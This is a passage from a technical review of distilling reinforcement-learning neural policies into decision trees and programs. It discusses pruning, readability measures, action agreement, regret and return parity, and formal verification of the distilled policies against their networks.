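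Ringer and Tokic's own pruning method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. The difficulty is that a rarely used branch can be vital. A branch that rescues a toppling pole may be needed only once in 20 episodes, but without it that episode ends early. The method therefore runs the pruned tree again and accepts the cut only if the return is at least

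*R*_min = min(max(*R*_last − Δ, Φ), *R*_base − Δ).

Here *R*_base is the return of the original tree, *R*_last is the return after the previous accepted cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest return allowed at any step. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next cut must leave at least 182. The return can keep falling this way until it reaches 160. If a cut raises the return to 215, the next cut must leave at least 190 rather than 205, so a lucky result does not block further pruning.

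When a batch fails, the method splits it in half and tries each half separately, until it isolates the nodes it cannot remove. It also merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which never changes the policy. Unlike the formula, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the lower of Φ and *R*_last − Δ, which would allow the return to fall below the floor.

Ringer and Tokic compared this method with two that use only the tree and its training data. One limits the tree's depth, and the other removes splits in groups that are nearly pure. Checking the return worked better in most of the environments. On cart-pole, it reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering performance.

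On continuous lunar lander, the effect was much less regular:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

The tree with 32 leaves had an average return of 206, which is higher than the 126-leaf tree's and above the usual threshold of 200 for solving the task, so an engineer might reasonably choose it. But removing one more leaf lowered the average by 38 points, and returns varied by about 90 to 160 points around these averages. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the chosen tree's performance, so this tree needs a fresh test before anyone relies on its average.

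### When the copy beats its teacher

A copy that scores higher than the network it imitates may seem paradoxical. A result that Bastani and colleagues prove on the way to their guarantee shows when this can happen. Let *Q* and *V* be the teacher's values. Then

return(student) − return(teacher) = Σ_t E[*Q*(*s*_t, student(*s*_t)) − *V*(*s*_t)],

where E denotes the average over the states the student reaches at step *t*. Each term measures what the student gains or loses by choosing its own action once and then letting the teacher take over.

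If the teacher is optimal, no other action can be better, so every term is zero or negative and no student can outperform it. If the teacher makes mistakes, some of the student's disagreements may be improvements. Suppose that in a typical episode the student disagrees 20 times, losing 0.5 in ten of those states and gaining 1 in the other ten. On average, it earns 5 more than its teacher. Imitation training doesn't select for such gains, because it either counts a disagreement as an error or ignores it, but a small model can still achieve them by chance.

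Smoothing is one way this can happen. A network may react to irrelevant details of the states on which it trained, and a small tree has too few leaves to reproduce those reactions. Ringer and Tokic suggest that overfitting explains why the lunar lander tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149. They offer a similar explanation for acrobot, where some pruning steps raised the tree's return, occasionally above that of the unpruned tree.

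For lunar lander, however, the teacher's score is doubtful. The teachers came from the software library Stable-Baselines3, which has a page for an agent with the same name. That page, *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, gives the agent's average return as 233.56, almost exactly what the tree earned. If this is the same agent, the teacher is about as good as the tree but did badly in Ringer and Tokic's test. One possible cause is randomness in how the network chose its actions. PPO networks give each action a probability, and an agent that samples from these probabilities often does worse than one that always takes the most probable action. A tree has no such randomness because each leaf holds one action. Running the teacher both ways would show whether this explains the gap.

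Selecting the best of many distilled policies can also make one appear better than its teacher. VIPER keeps the best of its *N* trees, and researchers who distill thousands of policies will find some that beat their teachers partly by luck. Only testing the selected policies on new episodes can distinguish luck from real improvement.

Parity can also be easy to reach when the teacher is weak. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled agents trained on *Ms. Pac-Man* with three different algorithms. The tree copied from the PPO agent scored higher than the agent itself. But the A2C agent took the same action throughout its recorded episodes. A single-leaf tree can copy that behaviour perfectly, so a perfect match would be no achievement.

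### Do small and fast mean readable?

Kohler and colleagues measured time per action, which roughly reflects the simulatability of a single action, and size in bytes, which roughly reflects that of the whole policy. The two measures can give opposite rankings. A large tree needs few comparisons to choose an action but takes up a lot of code, whereas a linear policy for half-cheetah needs 102 multiplications per action but its weights fit in a small table.

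User studies give some support for using computing effort as a measure of readability. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found in a user study that people take longer to work through a model by hand when it needs more operations. Neural networks took noticeably longer than decision trees or logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Kohler and colleagues found that their measures led to conclusions similar to those of user studies. This evidence makes the measures useful for comparing a tree with a network, but it does not establish that a tree with 40 leaves is easier to understand than one with 60.

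Another weakness of size in bytes is that it depends on coding style. Replacing `angular_velocity` with `w` and deleting the comments makes a program smaller but harder to read. Counting leaves avoids this problem, which is why Ringer and Tokic prefer it. They acknowledge that the contents of the tests also matter, since people may find a larger tree with familiar inputs more readable than a smaller one with obscure inputs.

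Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes the content into account. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account. Another tries to rewrite the program from the explanation alone. A third checks the explanation for jargon, to prevent it from simply restating the code. The score is how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original program's behaviour.

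They tried this on ten ordinary C programs and on deliberately unreadable programs for the same problems that had won an obscure-code contest. GPT-4 reconstructed every ordinary program and none of the unreadable ones. In one published pair, the unreadable version has four lines and the ordinary one has 13, so a line count would have wrongly ranked the unreadable version as easier to read.

The evidence for policies is weaker. Bashir and colleagues took 20 programs for a strategy game and added lines that did not affect play. Programs reconstructed from explanations of the clean versions chose the same action as the originals in 94.5 per cent of states. Agreement fell to 86.6 per cent with some useless lines and 73.2 per cent with more. This drop was expected, but counting lines would have ranked the versions the same way. A different program picked at random from the same collection agreed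 with the original in 73.3 per cent of states, so a score of 73 per cent can mean that the explanation conveyed almost nothing specific to the program.

Bashir and colleagues also did not compare the scores with people's understanding. They warn that a language model may know more about a game than the intended reader, and they still regard user studies as the best test. They advise against optimizing programs for the score, since a system could learn to produce explanations that help the second model without being readable.

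Which format does best in a user study also depends on whether researchers test people's predictions or ask for their preferences. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study with 231 participants who received an agent's policy as a tree, a program or a text. People predicted the agent's actions more accurately with the tree than with text, but rated an improved version of the text more useful than the tree. They found the program harder to use than the other formats.

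People can also predict an action correctly with little understanding. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people selected game states and asked them to work out a tree's action by following its tests. As in the SILVER trees for Atari games, the tests use unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A participant can therefore reach the right leaf without learning what in the game led to the action.

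## How is it measured whether the copy behaves like the network?

Researchers who call a copy faithful may mean that it takes the same actions as the network, that it takes similar actions, or only that it earns about as much reward. A copy can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The same measure can also give very different results depending on whether the tested states come from the network's episodes or the copy's.

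### Counting matching actions

The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the copy and the teacher choose the same action:

agreement = Σ_s *d*(*s*) *m*(*s*),

where *m*(*s*) is 1 if the two actions match in state *s* and 0 if they differ, and *d*(*s*) is the share of time steps that fall in *s*.

Agreement is the chance that the copy picks the network's action at a random moment, either while the network is in control (if *d* comes from the network's episodes) or while the copy is (if *d* comes from the copy's own). A copy that scores much higher on the network's states than on its own has probably drifted away from the states the network visits. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* computes agreement on 20,000 recorded state-action pairs kept out of training, so its score doesn't show how well a tree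 would agree with the network in the states the tree reaches by itself.

If the network chooses its actions at random according to probabilities, the researcher must also decide which action to compare with the copy's. Suppose the network gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A copy that always takes the first action matches the network's most probable action every time, but matches the action the network actually takes only 60 per cent of the time. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) copied networks into ordered lists of if-then rules in the logic programming language Prolog. He compared the rules with the network's most probable action, both in states the network reaches when it picks at random and in states it reaches when it always takes its most probable action.

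A high agreement rate can also mean little if the teacher nearly always takes the same action. If a driving network brakes in 2 per cent of states, a copy that never brakes can still agree with it in 98 per cent of them.

### Distance between continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a torque, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure distance instead. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (teacher's action − copy's action)². Its size depends on the units, so many papers convert it into

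R² = 1 − MSE / (variance of the teacher's actions),

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one that always outputs the teacher's average action.

Al-Tamari and Kadour report both measures for a tree that can choose only from a fixed set of forces. Training cannot remove all of such a tree's error. Suppose the teacher's forces are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the tree can output only −1, 0 or 1. If the tree always picks the nearest value, its MSE is 1/12. The variance of the teacher's forces is 1/3, so R² is 0.75. A low R² may therefore reflect coarse actions rather than poor imitation. The controller may also be unstable despite a high R², as the earlier example of a response that was too weak showed.

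### Return parity and regret

Return parity means that the copy gets about as much reward as the network. To test it, a researcher runs both from the same starting states and compares their average returns. The comparison needs a stated margin, because a difference too small to detect in a few noisy episodes may still matter. On acrobot, Garrido-Merchán's most detailed rule lists averaged 0.5 points less than the network, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 points less to 0.8 points more. This is good evidence of parity if a loss of about 2 points is acceptable.

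Policies with similar average returns can also differ in how much their returns vary between episodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, an acrobot tree averaged −86 and its teacher −84, but the spread of returns was 44 for the tree and 25 for the teacher.

Regret connects actions with return. In a state *s*, the copy's regret under the teacher's Q-function is

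regret(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, copy(*s*)),

and average regret is the mean of this quantity over all *T* steps of the copy's own episodes. With the sign reversed, the identity of Bastani and colleagues that explained how a copy can beat its teacher becomes

*T* × average regret = return(teacher) − return(copy).

The proof starts with *Q*(*s*, copy(*s*)), which equals the reward at this step plus the teacher's expected return from the next state. The regret at step *t* is therefore, on average, *V*(*s*_t) minus the reward minus *V*(*s*_t+1). When we add up all the steps, the value of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves *V*(*s*₀), the teacher's return, minus the total reward that the copy collects.

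The identity combines the teacher's values with the copy's states. Garrido-Merchán uses its mirror image, which combines the copy's values with the teacher's states:

return(teacher) − return(copy) = 1/(1 − *γ*) · Σ_s *d*(*s*) [*Q*(*s*, teacher(*s*)) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *d* comes from the teacher's discounted visits, and *Q* and *V* are the copy's. Either version gives the exact difference. Combining the teacher's values with the teacher's states is easiest to compute from recorded data, but the result is not exact.

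### A copy that agrees 99 per cent of the time and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task to compare plain agreement with their weighted loss. With its parameters set to *k* = 99 and *α* = 0.5, the task is a corridor with positions from −99 to 99. The agent starts at 0 and has 300 steps. It receives a reward of 299.5 for reaching position 99, at the right-hand end, and 300 for reaching a side exit by going down from position −98. Position −99, just beyond the side exit, gives no reward. The episode ends when the agent reaches either reward or leaves the corridor.

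The teacher is the best policy, which goes left to −98 and then down. It also heads for the side exit from anywhere else between the two ends. The copy must be one of two simple policies, "always left" or "always right".

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 100 | 100 |
| Positions where it agrees with the teacher | 99 | 1 |
| Return (teacher: 300) | 0 | 299.5 |
| Total regret | 300 | 0.5 |
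| Average regret over 300 steps | 1 | 0.0017 |

"Always left" makes a single mistake, when it walks past the side exit at −98, and loses the entire reward as a result. "Always right" does the opposite of what the teacher would do at every position from 0 to 98, and agrees with it only at 99, where just one action is available. Up to position 97, going right doesn't reduce the reward the teacher could still get, because it could turn round and reach the side exit in time. Only the step from 98 to 99 reduces that reward, by 0.5.

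These counts differ from the error rates in the paper's proof, which are 1/*T* for "always left" and 1 − 1/*T* for "always right", or 1/300 and 299/300 here. The first rate divides one mistake by all 300 steps, including those after the episode ends. Calculated the same way, the second should be 99/300. Dividing by the number of positions visited instead gives 1/100 and 99/100. The error does not affect the theorem, which requires only that the first rate shrinks towards zero in longer corridors while the second does not.

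The corridor also shows why regret has to be measured on the correct states. The teacher makes 99 decisions, at positions 0 to −98. At each of them, a single step to the right does not reduce the return, because the teacher could then walk back. "Always right" therefore has zero regret on the teacher's states. This would be true even if the right-hand end gave no reward, although the policy would then lose the full 300.

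### How disagreements add up

Over 1,000 steps, twice as many as in the earlier cart-pole calculation, a copy with 99 per cent agreement and independent errors has a chance of

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

of matching its teacher throughout, or about one episode in 23,000. The first disagreement comes after 100 steps on average. For an even chance of matching the whole episode, the copy would need to agree in 99.93 per cent of steps.

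In practice, a copy's errors are rarely independent. A copy with 99 per cent overall agreement can fail only in one unusual situation, which arises in a tenth of episodes, and match the teacher throughout the rest. The number of episodes without any disagreement is therefore also worth reporting.

If a copy is used only to explain the network, its errors do not compound, so 99 per cent agreement on the states the network visits means about ten wrong answers per 1,000 steps.

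Garrido-Merchán's lunar lander results show that agreement with the network on the states it visits can predict return poorly. Finer thresholds raised the copies' agreement on held-out states, but copies trained in one pass on the network's episodes crashed at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240. With a DAgger loop, the finest rule list reached a return of 155, compared with 221 for the network.

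A guarantee based on agreement alone is correspondingly weak. If the copy disagrees in a share *ε* of the teacher's discounted visits, and no reward is larger than *R* in size, the two returns can differ by at most

2*Rε* / (1 − *γ*)².

Garrido-Merchán checked this bound in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could compute everything exactly. For copies that disagreed with fully trained networks about 5 per cent of the time, the bound allowed a difference of 994, but the actual difference was 0.073, in favour of the copies. When he replaced the worst possible effect of each disagreement with its actual effect, the bound matched the actual difference exactly, because the copy's action was at least as good as the network's wherever they differed.

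### Equal return with different actions

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid with 14 substations. The network chooses among 219 ways of changing how lines and other equipment connect. They copied the network into a decision tree with 100 leaves and into a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees.

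| | Tree | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action as the network's first choice | 78.3% | 63.3% | – |
| Action among the network's top three | 99.9% | 93.8% | – |
| Average reward | 5,584.0 | 5,580.6 | 4,529.9 |
| Average steps survived (maximum 6,048) | 4,728.0 | 4,728.0 | 3,883.7 |

The tree and the forest earned almost exactly the same reward, although their agreement with the network differed by 15 percentage points. Neither agreement figure could be inferred from the rewards. Both copies outperformed the network, so their disagreements with it may have helped.

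The 78.3 per cent figure also needs a baseline. Two actions dominated the network's choices, and the largest leaf in the part of the tree that the paper shows assigns one of them to 89.6 per cent of the samples. A policy that always took this action might agree with the network nearly as often as the tree does. The top-three figure is even more lenient because it counts the network's third choice as a match even if that choice is much worse than the first.

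A copy's return can rise while its agreement with the network falls. In the key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán also copied networks whose training he had stopped early. He then edited the copied rules, keeping only changes that increased the return. The average return, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs, rose from 0.603 to 0.812, the highest possible return to three decimal places. Disagreement with the network also rose, from 29.2 to 31.5 per cent.

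### Familiar and unfamiliar states

Test states usually come from the same kind of episodes as the training data. Two policies that rely on different inputs can agree in nearly all of these states if the inputs rise and fall together. They may choose different actions in states where the inputs don't move together.

The power grid study supports this concern. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to see which inputs affected each policy's choices. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which equipment was connected where. Shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, but the tree's own tests support the same conclusion. If a familiar arrangement of connections occurred with unusual loads, the network might change its action while the tree kept the old one. The agreement test also covered only states in which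 at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so it did not measure agreement in calmer periods.

Garrido-Merchán directly tested how copies behave in unfamiliar states, using MiniGrid DoorKey, another key-and-door task. He copied networks on an 8-by-8 grid, then ran the copies on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids. Trees that tested absolute coordinates, such as whether the agent's column was 5 or higher, earned 0.505 to 0.612 on the original grid and zero on both new ones. The Prolog rules and the trees that used relative features, such as whether the agent was facing the key, earned about as much as the network on all three grids.

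Agreement with the network on the original grid did not predict which of these successful copies would do best on grids of other sizes. The relative trees agreed with the network in about 98.7 per cent of states and the Prolog rules in 90.7 per cent, yet the rules did equally well on the small grid and slightly better on the large one. However, the rules had help from a hand-written search that finds the shortest path to an object. Their high return on the new grids also doesn't show that they chose the same actions as the network there, because the agreement figures come only from the original grid size.

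### Training for agreement

VIPER gives critical states more weight, which suits a replacement. An explanation also has to be right in harmless states, where VIPER's trees may be careless. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add agreement to the score by which they select copies. Their method, FIPE, scores behaviour by

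return − *η* · (teacher's probability for the action − copy's probability)²,

where *η* sets how much a mismatch costs. In each round, FIPE collects data with a mixture of teacher and copy, fits a new copy, and keeps it if it scores higher than the old one. It also maintains a ranking of up to ten copies, which it updates with short tests.

FIPE was tested on battles in *StarCraft II*. The table gives results for two battles, one where the agent controls three marines and one where it controls eight. The copies were trees, a nearest-neighbour copy, which looks up similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which separates the actions with boundaries fitted to the data.

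| Copy | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 8 marines | Agreement, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE nearest neighbour | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

With three marines, the FIPE tree agreed with the network far more often than the VIPER tree did and won more battles. FIPE differs from VIPER in its score, in how it collects data and in how it selects copies, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. With eight marines, the gain in agreement was under 3 percentage points.

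The eight-marine results are also a real case like the corridor. Three of the copies agreed with the network in 76.5 to 76.9 per cent of states, but won 0.7, 22.8 and 78.8 per cent of their battles. The copy with the highest agreement won only 24 per cent. Some of the disagreements must have been far more harmful than others, or have led to far worse states.

Liu and colleagues also average agreement and rescaled return into one number. This hides the distinction that motivated their method, because a copy with perfect return and 50 per cent agreement gets 0.75, as does one with perfect agreement and half the return.

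Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, combine imitation with regret instead. Their method, EXPLAIN, fits a linear policy to a fixed set of the teacher's episodes, so it never has to ask the teacher about new states. It maximises

average of [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)] − *η* · (squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities),

with the teacher's values and the teacher's states. The corridor example showed that the first term can miss a large loss when used alone. The second term addresses this problem by keeping the copy close to the teacher, so that it reaches similar states. The paper adapts an earlier bound in which the copy's return falls short of the teacher's by at most

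−(average advantage) + *γ* / (2(1 − *γ*)³) · *D*²,

where the average advantage is the first term above and *D* is the difference between the policies in the state where they differ most. With *γ* = 0.99, the multiplier is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when *D* is below about 0.014. The bound motivates the method but guarantees almost nothing about an actual linear copy.

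In the main test, an agent balances a pole using 100 numbered actions. Dispoto and colleagues convert the numbers into forces with a sine function that goes through two full cycles, so most forces correspond to about four different action numbers. A copy could therefore choose a different number from the teacher at every step, with action agreement near zero, and still push the cart in almost the same way. In six runs each with 3, 5 and 10 teacher episodes, adding the first term gave a higher and steadier return than imitation alone. On mountain car with 50 actions, imitation alone was enough.

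They also copied a trading agent into a linear policy that amounts to a simple rule: buy when the best bid is for more units than the best offer, and sell when it is for fewer. The policy made a satisfactory profit compared with the agent. They report return curves but don't report how often the copy and the agent choose the same trade. Most inputs were important to the agent, whereas the rule uses only two. The rule may be a good summary of the agent or just another profitable strategy, and the share of matching trades would help show which.

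### What to report for each purpose

If a copy will replace the network, a paper should report the average, spread and worst returns from episodes in which the copy acts alone under the conditions of use. It should also check for harm that the reward doesn't measure. In one of Dmitruka and Freivalds's test episodes, the tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. If reliable Q-values exist, regret on the states the copy visits can show which decisions lose reward. Action agreement is optional here, though low agreement on those states can help locate drift.

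If a copy is meant to explain the network, a paper should report their agreement on the states the network visits. It should also specify whether the comparison uses the network's most probable action or the one it actually took, and what a policy that always takes the most common action would score. The paper should give separate figures for each action and for critical states, because the overall average can be high even if the copy is wrong whenever the network brakes. If people will use the explanation under new conditions, the test must include states from those conditions, labelled with the network's actions. For continuous actions, the error for each joint or motor is more useful than a single average.

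Claims about which inputs the network uses need a separate test, even when the copy chooses the same actions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, found that two models can make matching predictions while differing in which parts of the input influence them. It recommends testing a surrogate at the level of the analysis it will be used for. For the power grid tree, this would mean changing the line loads while keeping the connections fixed, and checking whether the tree and the network respond the same way.

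## What can be proved about a tree or program, and does the proof hold for the network?

Testing covers only the states reached in the test episodes. Formal verification proves that a policy has a stated property for every input in a given range, or finds an input where it fails. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER for this purpose, since a computer can check a small tree in seconds. But these checks apply to the tree, and the network may act differently.

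### Each leaf is a box

In an axis-aligned tree, the path to a leaf is a list of comparisons, such as *x* ≤ 1 and *y* > 6. These comparisons define a box in the input space, and the tree takes the same action everywhere inside it. To check whether a cart-pole tree ever pushes left when the pole leans more than 5 degrees to the right, a computer looks for a "push left" leaf whose box overlaps that range. A tree with 385 leaves needs at most 385 of these overlap checks.

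A network has no such short list. In the common ReLU network, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are at zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. Most of these never occur, but a verifier still has to rule them out.

The simplest property to check is robustness. A policy is robust at a state, to a margin of *ε*, if its action stays the same when every input changes by up to *ε*. Suppose a tree has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and the state is (3, 5). To reach a leaf that has a different action and requires *x* ≤ 1 and *y* > 6, *x* must fall by 2 and *y* must rise by just over 1. Both can change at once, so the distance to the leaf is the larger change, 2. The tree's margin at (3, 5) is the smallest such distance among all leaves with a different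 action. Bastani and colleagues compute each distance with a linear program. As printed, the program maximises *ε*, but this must be a misprint for "minimises", because the constraints put no upper limit on *ε*.

Computing the margin at five random states took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node Atari Pong tree, and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree from plain DAgger. The smaller tree's margins ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, was much slower on a neural policy that used the same inputs as the tree. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree was distilled from a different network, which played from screen images, so the experiment compares the speed of checking two separate policies.

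Bastani and colleagues chose to prove robustness partly because the proof needs no model of the game. But robustness is a weak property, since a tree that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust and still play terribly.

### Proofs about Pong and cart-pole

To prove that a policy never loses, a verifier also needs a description of how the game responds to each action. The equations for Atari Pong were not available, so Bastani and colleagues used a simpler game, in which a ball bounces around a 30-by-20 screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. To cover endless play, they needed to prove only that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from its new position, and the paddle never misses. They assumed that the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so a trip down the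 20-unit-high screen and back takes at most 40 steps.

The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each leaf, so linear inequalities can describe all 40 steps exactly. The researchers gave these inequalities to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, and used it to search for a game in which the ball starts in the upper half and does not come back. If no such game exists, the tree is correct.

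Z3 found the case described earlier, in which the 31-node tree can miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. The researchers used this case to find a region where the tree's action was clearly wrong, and they added a node at the top of the tree that takes a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also solved the problem, although this changes the game and not the policy. After either change, Z3 confirmed that the tree never loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds. The result is exact for the simplified game, which has frictionless bounces and a limited range of speeds.

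The safety proof for cart-pole is weaker. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays near upright if all four inputs start between −0.05 and 0.05. However, the proof covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode, and it replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation. The approximation is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof does not account for the remaining error, so strictly it holds only for the linear equations.

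Bastani and colleagues could prove stability over unlimited time by using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that keeps shrinking as the system moves. In the earlier example of an unstable copy, a deviation *x* becomes 1.1*x* plus the action at each step. If the action is −0.2*x*, then *x*² works as a Lyapunov function because it shrinks by 19 per cent per step, but the unstable copy's weaker action makes *x*² grow.

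For cart-pole, the measure is a quadratic formula in all four inputs. The researchers checked it with sum-of-squares optimization, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They proved in 3.9 seconds that the cart and pole settle to rest from any state in which each input is within 0.03 of zero. This range is narrower than the ±0.05 in the safety check, and the proof again relies on approximate equations, in this case degree-5 polynomials. There is also no neural network for the proof to carry over to, because this tree copied a classical controller.

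### Limits on the racing program's actions

Programs also allow proofs without a model of the environment, as long as the property concerns only their inputs and outputs. One proof shows that the TORCS acceleration program reacts smoothly. If the engine-speed reading changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last few steps, the accelerator changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

Because the program is short, we can nearly derive this bound by hand. The term for the latest rise in engine speed has a coefficient of 48.79, so it can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. The term for the current error has a coefficient of 3.97 and adds about 0.02. If the car crosses the edge of the narrow band around the centre line, the target switches between 0.40 and 0.44, which adds 0.16. The sum of recent errors adds very little, so the total is about 0.48. A similar proof shows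 that a steering program's output changes by at most 0.11 when the car's position on the track barely changes.

A further proof shows that the accelerator output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. This bound is of little use in TORCS, since the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway. None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require equations for the car and the road.

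### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applies the approach to drones that share messages while searching for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. With five drones, the depth-15 trees described earlier agree with the networks in 97.9 per cent of held-out cases. This agreement depended on 50 hand-designed input features. Trees that used the drones' raw observations instead reached only 78.2 per cent.

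The paper translates the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that calculates how likely an event is in a system with a finite number of states. A joint model of all the drones would have too many states, so PRISM checks them in pairs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for all the pairs, and five drones form ten pairs. Checking the five-drone team took 52 minutes and showed that it met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. Checking a seven-drone team took almost four hours. The table compares some of the five-drone results with 10,000 simulated episodes in which the original networks flew the drones.

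| Event within 200 steps | Requirement | Tree model | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones capture all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

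The tree model's figures are estimates, not strict limits. Checking a pair in PRISM requires information about how the other drones behave, which the paper estimates from 1,000 recorded runs. It acknowledges that the results are not provably conservative, but claims that the collision risk would stay below 1 per cent even with the worst-case error in these estimates. For seven drones, however, that error adds 1.68 percentage points to a risk of 0.41 per cent, for a total of 2.09 per cent.

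The paper also tries to carry the result over to the networks. A tree and its network can produce different episodes only if they disagree at some step. If they disagree in a share *ε* of states and an episode has *H* steps, then

risk(network) ≤ risk(tree) + *Hε*.

With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the limit on the collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Proving a collision risk below 1 per cent this way would require disagreement below 0.0035 per cent.

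The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulation. It is good evidence for the tested conditions, but the researchers could have run the simulation without any trees. For a single agent with a finite number of states, other tools avoid the gap between tree and network. COOL-MC, for example, runs the network on each state and builds the model from the resulting actions.

### Can verifiers check the network itself?

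Reluplex dates from 2017, so its running times are a poor guide to what current tools can do. Many newer verifiers start by bounding each neuron's output. Suppose that, for the inputs being checked, the weighted sum *z* in a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3. The neuron's output is then at least 0 and at most ¾(*z* + 1), the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The verifier combines these bounds across neurons to quickly bound the network's output. If the result is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, *z* below zero and *z* above zero. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter.

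*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) report on a yearly contest between tools that verify neural networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with splitting, won in both years. One standard problem set, ACAS Xu, consists of networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original checks on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per check.

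The 2026 report also gives the share of checks finished within a time limit for much larger networks, which are image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of all 60,000 checks unfinished, and 14 per cent of those on the hardest network.

The contests also include controllers, and one problem set concerns the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to check the stability of a neural policy except to test a fine grid of states. On their cart-pole tree, that method ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of the one they had found in 3.9 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues report that by 2025 the α,β-CROWN team had a new technique that could more than halve the running time of neural stability checks. Another problem set covers control tasks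 with two to six inputs and requires proof that a safety condition holds at every state in a bounded range. If the condition holds, the controller stays safe indefinitely.

An engineer with a small network and few inputs may therefore no longer need a tree to get a proof. But the networks in these two control sets are still small, with at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and the quadrotor's equations of motion are themselves approximated by a small network. Both reports describe network verification as an open problem. The tools can also give wrong answers, and the contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

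### Carrying a proof over to the network

The toy Pong tree had a fault that its network did not share, and the reverse can happen in any state where a network and its verified tree disagree. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether their network had other faults. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a program's safety proof does not automatically extend to the network it imitates.

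The simplest solution is to run the tree instead of the network. The proof then covers the policy in use, provided that the proof's assumptions about the environment hold. If an object extractor supplies the tree's inputs, the proof does not cover the extractor's errors.

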